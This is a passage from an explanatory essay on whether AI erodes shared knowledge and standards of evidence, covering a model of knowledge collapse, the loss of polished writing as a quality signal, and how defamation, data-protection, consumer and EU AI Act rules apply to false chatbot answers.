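5. The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people add to it.

*X* measures how precisely the community knows the general facts. Each period it changes as follows:

*X*(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*)]

Here *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If nobody makes an effort, *X* falls every period.

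Whether the stock of general knowledge, *X*, can fall to zero depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward for learning. When the reward falls by 1%, effort falls by about ε%. As general knowledge runs out, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, so people make less effort. But a smaller stock also takes less effort to maintain. When *X* is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², and the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power ε/2.

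If *X* halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. When ε is 2, people's effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. When ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth and the stock keeps shrinking. The threshold between recovery and decline is ε = 4.

Below that line, more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge, but no finite accuracy eliminates it. Above the line, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount needed, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses all its general knowledge, whatever it started with. In both cases, people are best off with moderately accurate AI (given a mild technical condition). Pooling knowledge among more people always helps.

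An ε above 4 means that people respond strongly, cutting their effort by more than a third if the reward for learning falls by 10%. The paper does not estimate ε for any real group, and it notes that compulsory training, as in medicine, keeps effort from falling so easily. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In an extension where AI produces some knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. Machine-written proofs suggest that the extension is more realistic, at least in mathematics.

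*Your LLM needs a grandmother* (Robbins) objects that the generations in the model are identical and don't overlap. Real communities include older people who learned before AI and can teach the young. Robbins argues that adding them would change the results about when knowledge survives. It seems right that this would affect the speed of any collapse, but whether it would prevent one depends on whether the young have knowledge to pass on when they are old.

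Acemoglu and colleagues cite real-world evidence from studies of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and Wikipedia. Activity fell on Stack Overflow as people turned to chatbots, and Wikipedia lost readers and new writing on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. MIT's Stone Center, which published their paper, calls this evidence "suggestive" in a plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), which is fair. The evidence fits the assumption that people contribute less when AI helps them, but it doesn't show that knowledge shrank, because many of the questions people stopped posting may already have had answers.

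According to the summary, the model also implies a temporary moratorium on such AI to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. That would be a drastic step given how little anyone knows about ε. It would immediately make people's decisions worse in order to prevent a loss that may never come.

In the model, people know exactly how accurate the AI is and give its advice the right weight, but the experiments on reliance found that real people don't. If they overestimate a chatbot, they will cut their effort as if its advice were excellent when it is only fairly good. Fluent but poorly grounded text could therefore reduce learning without improving decisions. Embarrassing public errors may help by reminding people to keep learning.

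### When good prose stops meaning anything

Readers have long used good writing as a rough sign of careful work, because someone who spent weeks on the wording had usually spent some time on the facts. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that such signals are informative when they are harder to produce for people who lack the quality in question. AI lets everyone produce polished prose with almost no time or effort.

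Suppose half of all reports are careful. If 80% of careful reports and 20% of careless ones are polished, then out of 100 reports, 40 are careful and polished and 10 are careless and polished. A polished report is therefore careful 40 times out of 50, or 80% of the time. Now let AI raise the shares to 95% and 90%:

| | Careful reports that are polished | Careless reports that are polished | Chance that a polished report is careful | Chance that an unpolished report is careful |
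|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| With AI | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| If careless writers use AI more | 80% | 95% | 46% | 80% |

In the second row, polish raises the reader's confidence in a report only from 50% to 51%. In the third, polish counts slightly against a report, so clumsy writing counts in its favor.

Kusumegi and colleagues found a pattern in scientific papers similar to the one in the third row. They examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and used the wording of the abstracts to judge which authors had used AI. After authors began using it, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, compared with similar authors who hadn't. The researchers also measured the complexity of the writing with a standard formula based on sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication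 in a journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for those written with it.

The same reversal appeared in the scores that reviewers gave 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Those scores are a useful check because many of the preprints were at most 18 months old, which makes publication a poor measure of their quality. Long words and sentences aren't the same as good prose, though, and the comparison doesn't show that AI made any paper worse, since researchers with weaker results may have relied on it more. Either way, an editor who used complex writing as a sign of quality would now be misled.

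*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports a similar loss in hiring. On Freelancer.com, programmers apply for small jobs by submitting a price and a short written proposal. Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and applicants who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

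After AI writing tools spread, tailoring a proposal no longer predicted success, and employers were much less willing to pay for it. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones took less effort on average.

To estimate the effect of losing written proposals as a signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without them. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing. In the simulation, nothing replaces this signal, but employers could, for example, pay applicants to take a short test, which would recover some of the information.

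Judging work by its prose was also unfair, because writing good English took far more effort for a biologist in Seoul than for one in Boston. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI raised output most among researchers with Asian names, by as much as 89% for those at Asian institutions. Readers may now give a proper reading to some of the careful work they used to dismiss for its clumsy English.

### Distrust of sound text

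A reader who learns that polish is weak evidence of reliability will also trust careful reports less. In the example above, a careful author could once raise a reader's confidence to 80% by writing well, but the same effort now results in only 51%. The reader is right to be less confident, because polished reports as a group are less reliable than before, but has lost a way to tell careful reports from careless ones.

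The hiring data come closest to measuring such a decline. Employers stopped favoring tailored proposals, even those that able workers had written with care, and in the simulation the most capable workers lost the most. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will fall back on the author's reputation and university. That would undo much of the gain for researchers who write in a second language, and it would also protect careless work by famous researchers.

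Someone may accept a chatbot's answer to their own question and dismiss a stranger's well-written article as probably AI, without judging either by its evidence. This distrust can therefore coexist with the overtrust in chatbots seen in the experiments.

Distrust can raise standards of evidence if readers respond by asking for the data, or lower them if readers respond by believing only people on their own side. Which response is more common probably depends on how much work it takes to look at the evidence.

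### Reasons for doubt

Critics expected the printing press and the web to spread error too, and they were partly right. In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the press reproduced the mistake in every copy. But identical copies let distant readers find the same error and agree on a correction, and over the following centuries scholars built journals, indexes and reference libraries. This suggests that people can adapt, though it took a lot of deliberate work. Hila points out that the comparison is limited because earlier technologies mainly gave people more information to reason about, whereas language models can be used to do the reasoning.

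AI has made it easier to check claims as well as to write them. Zhao and colleagues used a language model for part of their audit of references, which they could hardly have done by hand. If checking a claim eventually takes as little effort as generating it, people could correct errors faster than they spread. So far, though, these easier checks mostly establish only that a source exists. A checker built on the same model that wrote the text may also make the same mistakes.

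Any decline also has to be measured against how people formed beliefs before AI. Many had no expert to ask and relied on a relative, a half-remembered article or the first search result. In the puzzle experiments, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time left people slightly more accurate than they were alone, and current models are far better than that. This is a strong objection to the view that AI has made individuals worse informed overall, but a weaker one to the collective argument, because in the model of knowledge collapse everyone gains from AI in the short run and loses later.

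The evidence also covers too short a period to show or rule out a decline in shared standards. ChatGPT is four years old, and the estimates of AI writing in science stop in 2024. Professional norms usually change over decades, as one generation trains the next.

### What would count as evidence?

Counting errors isn't enough, because better models can reduce errors while people check less and less. A measure of standards has to capture what people do when an error is there to find. These measurements would help if researchers repeated them every year:

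| Measurement | Would suggest decline | Would suggest no decline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims in a random sample of papers, court filings and official reports that their cited sources support | It falls, or stays level while AI models become more accurate | It rises along with the models' accuracy |
| Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | It falls | It holds steady or rises |
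| How fast people correct errors, compared with how fast they copy them | Copying is faster | Correction is faster |
| What courts, schools and agencies accept in practice | An AI answer replaces a source they used to require | They still ask for the source and look at it |
| New questions and solutions on public forums | They become rarer and nothing replaces them | Only repeated questions disappear, or AI adds new solutions |
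| How well readers tell sound text from unsound text | They get worse, by trusting or doubting everything | They find new signs of care to replace polish |

Planted errors would give the clearest answer, because researchers would know how many there were to find. A journal could tell its reviewers that a few manuscripts each year are tests, put one false reference and one misdescribed source in each test, and record how many the reviewers find. Each reviewer would lose a few hours, and the journal would learn whether its reviewers still open the sources as AI improves.

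## What can rules about false or harmful content reach?

Courts and regulators can deal with individual errors without waiting for such measurements, because the law already has many rules about false statements. A content rule is a legal rule that applies because of the content of a particular output. Defamation law, for example, gives people a claim against anyone who publishes a damaging falsehood about them. A structural rule governs how people and systems produce, support, present or check outputs, regardless of any one output's content. The Georgia court's requirement that people disclose AI use in their filings is structural, because it applies whether the citations are real or invented.

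Most content rules are older than chatbots. Judges and regulators are now working out how those rules apply when a chatbot produces a false sentence that nobody at the company wrote or even saw.

### Data protection

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also applies in Norway. Its accuracy principle requires organisations that handle information about an identifiable person to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. That person can ask for a correction, complain to a national regulator or sue for compensation.

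Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it could tell him about himself. According to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, it falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that the false story also accused him of trying to murder a third son. ChatGPT correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which would have made the false claims more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

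The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on Holmen's behalf in 2025, arguing that the output broke the accuracy principle. Holmen wants the regulator to fine OpenAI. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*. The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision.

Even if a ruling favoured Holmen, the error would be hard to correct. A bank can fix a customer's address by changing one record, but ChatGPT writes a new answer each time, so there may be no record to change. OpenAI could block every answer about Holmen, but users would then get no correct information about him either. Having the chatbot search for sources first would make errors rarer. Li and colleagues describe a report in which Sweden's data protection authority recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review to make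 outputs more accurate. These measures could improve answers on any subject, but the accuracy principle applies only to personal data.

### Defamation in the United States

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) sets out what a defamation plaintiff must prove in that state. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party who understands its defamatory meaning, and cause injury. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

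Businesses can sometimes prove injury by pointing to lost sales. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, but no court seems to have ruled on whether Google is liable.

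Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a harder case because he must prove malice. He lists 22 false outputs from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he pleaded guilty to shooting a man in the leg. He also says the tools cited invented sources. A program can't act knowingly or recklessly in the legal sense, so Starbuck needs evidence that people at Google did. He says he first alerted the company in a post on X in December 2023, and that its legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, before the outputs he is suing over.

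In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. The ruling allows the case to continue but decides little about AI. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that question.

It is hard to find out who saw a chatbot's answer. Starbuck alleges that the false statements reached 2,843,917 people, a number that came from Google's AI. Google replied that Starbuck can't call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output. The objection seems sound, but Google's records may contain a better number, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

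In a similar case in Illinois, James Keene is suing over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence, in one instance "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene has since added that the false statements continued until late that month, long after he complained.

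A law known as Section 230 usually gives American websites strong protection from lawsuits over what their users post. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), by the law professor Eugene Volokh and a colleague, discusses why that protection doesn't extend to text that a company's own AI generates. In its motion against Starbuck, Google did not rely on Section 230 and argued only about publication, malice and damages.

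### Defamation in Germany

German courts have ordered companies to stop repeating AI-generated falsehoods. In January 2026, somebody searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

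The publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a legal warning on 2 February. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the companies complained again through its online form. Eight days after the first warning, a search still produced much the same text. On 28 May a Munich regional court, in LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

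Google argued that it had only summarised other people's pages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier ruled that search engines need not check pages in advance, because people couldn't find their way around the web without them. The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

- The overview answered the question in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
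- Google can compare its text with those pages without contacting whoever wrote them.
- People can search the web without an overview.
- The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because they had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, some victims would have nobody to sue.

Google also said that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared the overview to a headline, which a newspaper is responsible for even if the article corrects it. They added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In the experiments on reliance, people who consulted a chatbot usually followed its answer, which supports the judges' view of readers.

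*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) concludes that any company using such a system to communicate with the public now "owns what that system says". That goes further than the judgment, because the judges did not decide whether Google would have had to check the overview before anyone complained. They did not need to, since the publisher had complained twice. The order is also preliminary, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal.

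A Hamburg court also ruled against the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, after Grok falsely stated that a German association received government funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). This claim was much milder than an accusation of murder or fraud, so German law can apply to fairly small falsehoods if they concern a particular person or organisation.

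### Consumer and contract law

A company may also have to answer for what its chatbot tells customers about the company's products. Li and colleagues describe an Air Canada passenger who asked the airline's chatbot about special discounts. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for reimbursement after flying. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares that decision with a German one from May 2026. Someone asked the chatbot on a cosmetic medicine practice's website whether the two doctors who ran the practice were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. In later answers, the chatbot gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

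The practice said the chatbot worked autonomously and drew only on the practice's web pages and FAQs, which contained no such claim. If so, a retrieval system produced a false answer from accurate sources. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled that the chatbot was simply a tool the practice used to talk to customers. It pointed out that the practice had been able to fix the problem easily once someone complained.

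A consumer association brought this case under Germany's law against misleading commercial practices, which lets such associations sue on behalf of consumers in general, so no patient had to come forward. The court ordered the defendant to stop making the claims and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. The defendant can still appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Contract law is less useful against makers of general chatbots, because they seldom promise that an answer will be right. Wachter and colleagues collected notices that several providers displayed in the early years. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information", and Google told Gemini users to double-check its responses. A user who saw such a notice would struggle to argue that the provider had guaranteed a correct answer. The notices matter less in defamation cases such as the Munich one, where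 the victim is a third party who may never have used the product.

### Platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly governs services that carry other people's content, such as social networks and online marketplaces. A service that stores what its users post isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Anyone can report such material. If a user posts a chatbot's defamatory story on a social network, the network must treat it like any other post.

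The DSA relies on other laws, such as defamation law, to determine what users may not post, and does not itself make false statements illegal. In the Munich case, Google invoked the DSA's protection for hosting services, but the judges rejected this defence because the overview was Google's own content. The publisher's claim came from German civil law, not the DSA.

Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to public health. This duty covers the total effect of a service, so it could apply to misleading answers that are individually lawful. But it is closer to a structural rule, because it requires companies to manage risks and doesn't prohibit any particular answer. The European Commission can fine companies that neglect the duty. It applies to a chatbot only if regulators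 class the chatbot as a platform or a search engine.

### One health answer, six kinds of law

Suppose ten million people with a sore throat ask a chatbot whether vitamin C will help, and it replies, "Yes. Taking vitamin C as soon as you feel a cold coming on will shorten it." In trials, people who took vitamin C every day had slightly shorter colds, but starting only after a cold had begun made no consistent difference. The chatbot's answer is confident and mildly misleading, but it names nobody and breaks no contract.

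| Law | Who can use it | What they can obtain | Why it doesn't reach this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy principle | The person described, or a regulator | Correction, compensation, a fine on the company | The answer contains no personal data |
| Defamation | The person or organisation described | Damages, or an order to stop | It refers to nobody |
| Contract | The customer | Compensation | The provider didn't promise a correct answer |
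| Consumer protection | Customers, consumer associations, regulators | Compensation, or an order to stop | The provider isn't selling vitamin C |
| Competition | Other businesses | Damages, or an order to stop | No business can easily show that it lost customers |
| Digital Services Act | Anyone, by reporting illegal content | Removal of the content | The answer is lawful, and no user posted it |

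Small changes would bring the answer under one of these laws. If an online pharmacy's chatbot gave the same answer with a link to buy the tablets, a consumer association could probably challenge it as the one in Hamm did. Inventing a trial would not be enough to bring the general chatbot's answer under these laws, but if the chatbot credited the trial to a real scientist, she could argue that the reference was inaccurate personal data about her. The effect on the person with a cold would be much the same in each case.

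A Frankfurt court has already heard a case about a health answer that named nobody. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* describes how plastic surgeons sued Google over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. One sentence suggested that surgeons cut through the penis itself, when they actually cut the ligaments that hold it in place. The surgeons feared that this would put off patients, so they sued under competition law, which prohibits a dominant company from unfairly obstructing other businesses.

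In September 2025 the judges dismissed the application, finding that the overview was "ultimately not false" because its later bullet points explained the operation correctly. They also said that health information must meet particularly strict standards of accuracy and clarity, and that a false overview could amount to unfair obstruction. So a misleading health answer can lead to a lawsuit even if it names nobody. But the surgeons sued to protect their business, and they would have had no reason to complain about an error that brought them more patients. The vitamin C answer is a similar error because it helps the companies that sell the tablets.

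Someone who suffers serious harm has a reason to sue. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. To win, he will have to prove that the advice was wrong and that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner.

### Harm without a claimant

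If one in ten of the people who got the vitamin C answer bought a €6 bottle because of it, together they would spend €6 million. Each would lose €6, far less than the cost of consulting a lawyer. Most would never learn of the loss, because colds go away on their own and the tablets would seem to have worked. Even a buyer who became suspicious might no longer have a copy of the chatbot's answer, and asking again might produce a different one.

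Collective lawsuits can reduce the cost problem by combining many small claims. Consumer associations can also help with the discovery problem, since they can test a chatbot themselves and sue without finding a victim. But both still need a legal rule that the provider has broken. The rules the Hamm association used cover what a business tells customers in order to sell its goods or services, and no similar rule covers general advice from a chatbot.

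Wachter and colleagues looked for such a rule in EU law. They found that duties to tell the truth are few, often vague, and mostly limited to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. A doctor who gave the vitamin C advice would at least have professional duties to a particular patient. Wachter and colleagues conclude that subtle inaccuracies fit none of the usual legal categories of harmful speech.

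Content rules also depend on someone discovering the output. Holmen found the story about him only because he asked ChatGPT about himself, and Wolf River found out after its customers had left. Most chatbot answers appear in private conversations, where the person they describe can't see them and the reader may have no reason to doubt them.

### The case for content rules

These gaps don't necessarily mean that content rules have failed. People have always given each other slightly wrong advice about colds, and the law has good reasons not to intervene. If every misleading health claim were unlawful, judges would have to decide questions that scientists haven't settled. Chatbot providers would probably refuse to answer many health questions, including ones their chatbots answer better than any other source available to the user. Content rules avoid these problems by applying only to particular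 falsehoods and, usually, only when someone has been harmed by them.

Rules about false or harmful content are also familiar. Adams decided Google's motion using established defamation law, and the Hamm judges relied on an earlier ruling about software that drafts contracts. Companies' lawyers already know these rules, and victims can use them now, without waiting for a legislature to define a well-supported answer. In the Munich case, the judges found that the EU's AI Act does not displace ordinary civil claims.

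Complaints under these rules have also led to corrections. After the Munich publisher complained, Google's overview began to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The medical practice switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the association's letter, then added an instruction and a filter to keep the German word for "specialist" out of the chatbot's answers. That solved the legal problem, but the practice's website had advertised other doctors who really were specialists, and the filter would presumably stop the chatbot from mentioning their qualifications as well.

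A chatbot with millions of users can repeat the same mistake about vitamin C to everyone who asks. A friend who makes that mistake misleads only a few people, and other friends may disagree, so the comparison with ordinary bad advice is weaker for the chatbot. A law against the false claim itself would still be a poor remedy, because it would also apply to the friend.

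## Should the law regulate how answers are produced and supported?

A law could instead regulate the company that runs the chatbot, but not the friend. It might require the company to test how often its health answers are wrong, show readers what supports each claim, or let outside auditors examine the results. It wouldn't ban the claim about vitamin C. Nobody would have to prove a loss, and a regulator could act before anyone bought the tablets.

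The EU's AI Act already contains such rules, but its accuracy duties have not taken effect yet, and they won't cover most chatbot answers when they do.

### What structural rules could require

Each of the requirements below could help readers, but a company could also comply with each of them without helping anyone.

| Requirement | What the company would do | How it could comply without helping |
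|---|---|---|
| Tested calibration | Show that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time | Give every answer the same confidence |
| Visible sources | Link each factual claim to a source | Link to real pages that don't support the claim |
| Abstention | Have the model decline when it is too unsure | Decline nearly every hard question |
| Published error rates | Test the system and report the results | Choose easy questions |
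| Warnings that work | Show in an experiment that a warning makes readers reject more wrong answers | Scare readers away from right answers too |
| Human review | Have a qualified person check the text | Have one person approve hundreds of texts an hour |
| Outside audits | Let independent testers examine the system | Hire auditors who look only at paperwork |

A regulator could close many of these loopholes by combining two measurements. For example, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time could claim 80% confidence in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but readers would learn nothing about which answers to doubt, so the regulator would also have to measure how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a regulator that limits wrong answers would also need to measure how many answers are right.

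In the vitamin C example, requiring the chatbot to show sources that support its claim would probably help most. The company would struggle to find a trial showing that tablets work once a cold has begun, so the chatbot would have to change its answer or state that it had no support. Human review would be impractical, because one person working full time would need about eight years to check a million answers at a minute each. Review is better suited to published reports and court filings, where one text may affect many people.

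### Accuracy and oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their intended use, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and affect its safety.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently. Providers must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measure they used. The Act sets no minimum figure. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the standard should rise as AI improves. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies open questions about what "appropriate"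 means, which is hard to define across such a wide range of technologies and uses. The duty to state a figure may therefore be more useful than the duty to reach an appropriate level, because a hospital or employer can test the figure before buying the system.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own earlier outputs. Providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones. A similar worry is that errors will enter the training data of future models, but the duty applies only to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale.

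The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not change much, since students in a study by Jones and colleagues noticed that an AI was often wrong but kept accepting its answers.

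The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. An inspector can verify these checks far more easily than awareness.

### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

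| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff | Providers and professional users of AI | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models | Model providers | August 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and label some published text | Providers and professional users | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI output | Providers of generative AI | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
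| Accuracy and human oversight, listed uses | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy and human oversight, regulated products | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a provider starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling that system without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

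The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to "take measures to support" that knowledge and need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Why most chatbot answers escape the accuracy duties

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for. General conversation is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a general chatbot's answer about vitamin C falls outside Article 15, however many people read it. Oddly, the list covers a tool intended to help judges research the law but not one intended for lawyers, even though a lawyer's unchecked draft can become a judge's order, as happened in *Payne*.

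Li and colleagues argue that the Act requires accuracy where other safeguards already exist, but not where readers may need it most. Their examples of tasks outside the accuracy duties are summarising legal documents, evaluating CVs and answering questions about health. The legal and health examples are good, but the CV example is poor. Recruitment is on the Act's list of uses that carry these duties, and an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants can take on a provider's duties. Li and colleagues also say that the accuracy duties cover only the listed uses, which overlooks regulated products such as medical devices.

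An ordinary chatbot has transparency duties rather than accuracy duties. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains them. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Commission expects the notice to help people "calibrate their trust". That seems optimistic, because participants in the experiments on reliance knew they were using a chatbot and still trusted it too much. The notice also does not show whether a particular answer is right.

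Providers must also mark AI output in a way that software can detect, except for source code and very short outputs. These marks could help developers keep AI text out of training data, although rewording the text may remove them.

The rule closest to a grounding requirement makes organisations label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. An organisation can leave out the label only if somebody holds legal responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content. According to the European Commission, a reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, so checking the spelling isn't enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

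If Australia had had such a rule in 2025, the AI-written parts of Deloitte's report would have needed a label unless a knowledgeable person had reviewed them and a publisher had taken legal responsibility for them. The rule would not have covered the police report about Maccabi fans, because that report was not meant for the public. A report could also avoid needing a label even if a careless reviewer had missed its false references.

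### Duties on general-purpose models

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, have separate duties. *Article 53*, published on the European Commission's website, requires them to record how they trained and tested a model and what the tests found. They must give these records to regulators on request, and give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. They must also publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. None of these duties requires the model's answers to be accurate or supported. Providers of most open-source models don't have to keep the technical records.

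Because the most powerful models may pose "systemic risks", their providers must also evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The usual threshold for these extra duties is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations during training. In 2024 Wachter and colleagues thought that misinformation might come to count as a systemic risk, but doubted that careless speech would. A year later, Li and colleagues noted that the risks listed in the EU's code of practice for these models included cybercrime and chemical weapons but not hallucination.

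Li and colleagues also object to using a model's size as a sign of risk, since a small model can mislead people as easily as a large one. Their criticism of the size threshold is fair when the risk is hallucination, because newer and more capable models tend to give fewer wrong answers. But the largest models tend to have the most users, so even a low error rate can affect many people. The number of users would be a better basis for rules about ungrounded answers.

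### Rules in other countries

In the United States, companies already have to support their advertising claims. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and claimed that it produced fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries. The attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a settlement in September 2024, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. However, a company can avoid these obligations by publishing no figure.

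California has a rule similar to the EU's on published text, but for medicine. Since January 2025, clinics that use AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so and explain how to reach a person. They don't need the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

The UK's data protection regulator has consulted on how its accuracy principle applies to training data and AI output, as Li and colleagues describe. That principle, like the EU's, covers only personal data.

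China's rules come closest to a general accuracy duty. Measures in force since August 2023 require providers of public AI services to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft had required the output itself to be true and accurate, which is less realistic for a system that writes by prediction. But the same measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese regulators can police political opinions along with factual errors.

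### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want the EU to create a legal duty for large language model providers to minimise careless speech. The duty would cover both general chatbots and commercial products built on them. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth", meaning reliable reference material, and draw on a wider and more representative range of sources. Open, democratic processes would guide this work.

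They first looked for an existing duty that courts or legislators could extend:

- Archives and libraries must keep accurate records. People now use chatbots to look up facts, so similar duties might suit them. Among the laws connected with free expression, Wachter and colleagues find this route the most promising.
- Researchers must be truthful, and this can include researchers at private companies. But a duty on OpenAI's research staff wouldn't necessarily change ChatGPT.
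- Schools must teach in an "objective, critical and pluralistic" way. This might cover a chatbot made for teaching.
- Businesses must accept limits that serve the public interest. The EU's top court has upheld a ban on advertising wine as "easily digestible". Careless speech would be harder to fit in, because its harm is less direct than a risk to health.

Product liability law also covers too little. New EU rules, which member countries must adopt by 9 December 2026, cover software, but they provide compensation only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. They would not cover the loss of someone who wastes €6 on vitamin C.

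Wachter and colleagues find the best precedent in a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete. When people typed a businessman's name, Google suggested adding the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". Google argued that its software only reflected what other users had searched for. The judges decided that readers would take the suggestions to mean that he had some connection with Scientology and fraud. They also treated the suggestions as Google's own content, because Google's software had produced them.

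As with a chatbot, the software combines words according to patterns in what people have written, nobody at the company approves the result, and readers take it as a statement about the world. The ruling therefore undermines the defence that a company isn't responsible for text its software assembled from other people's words.

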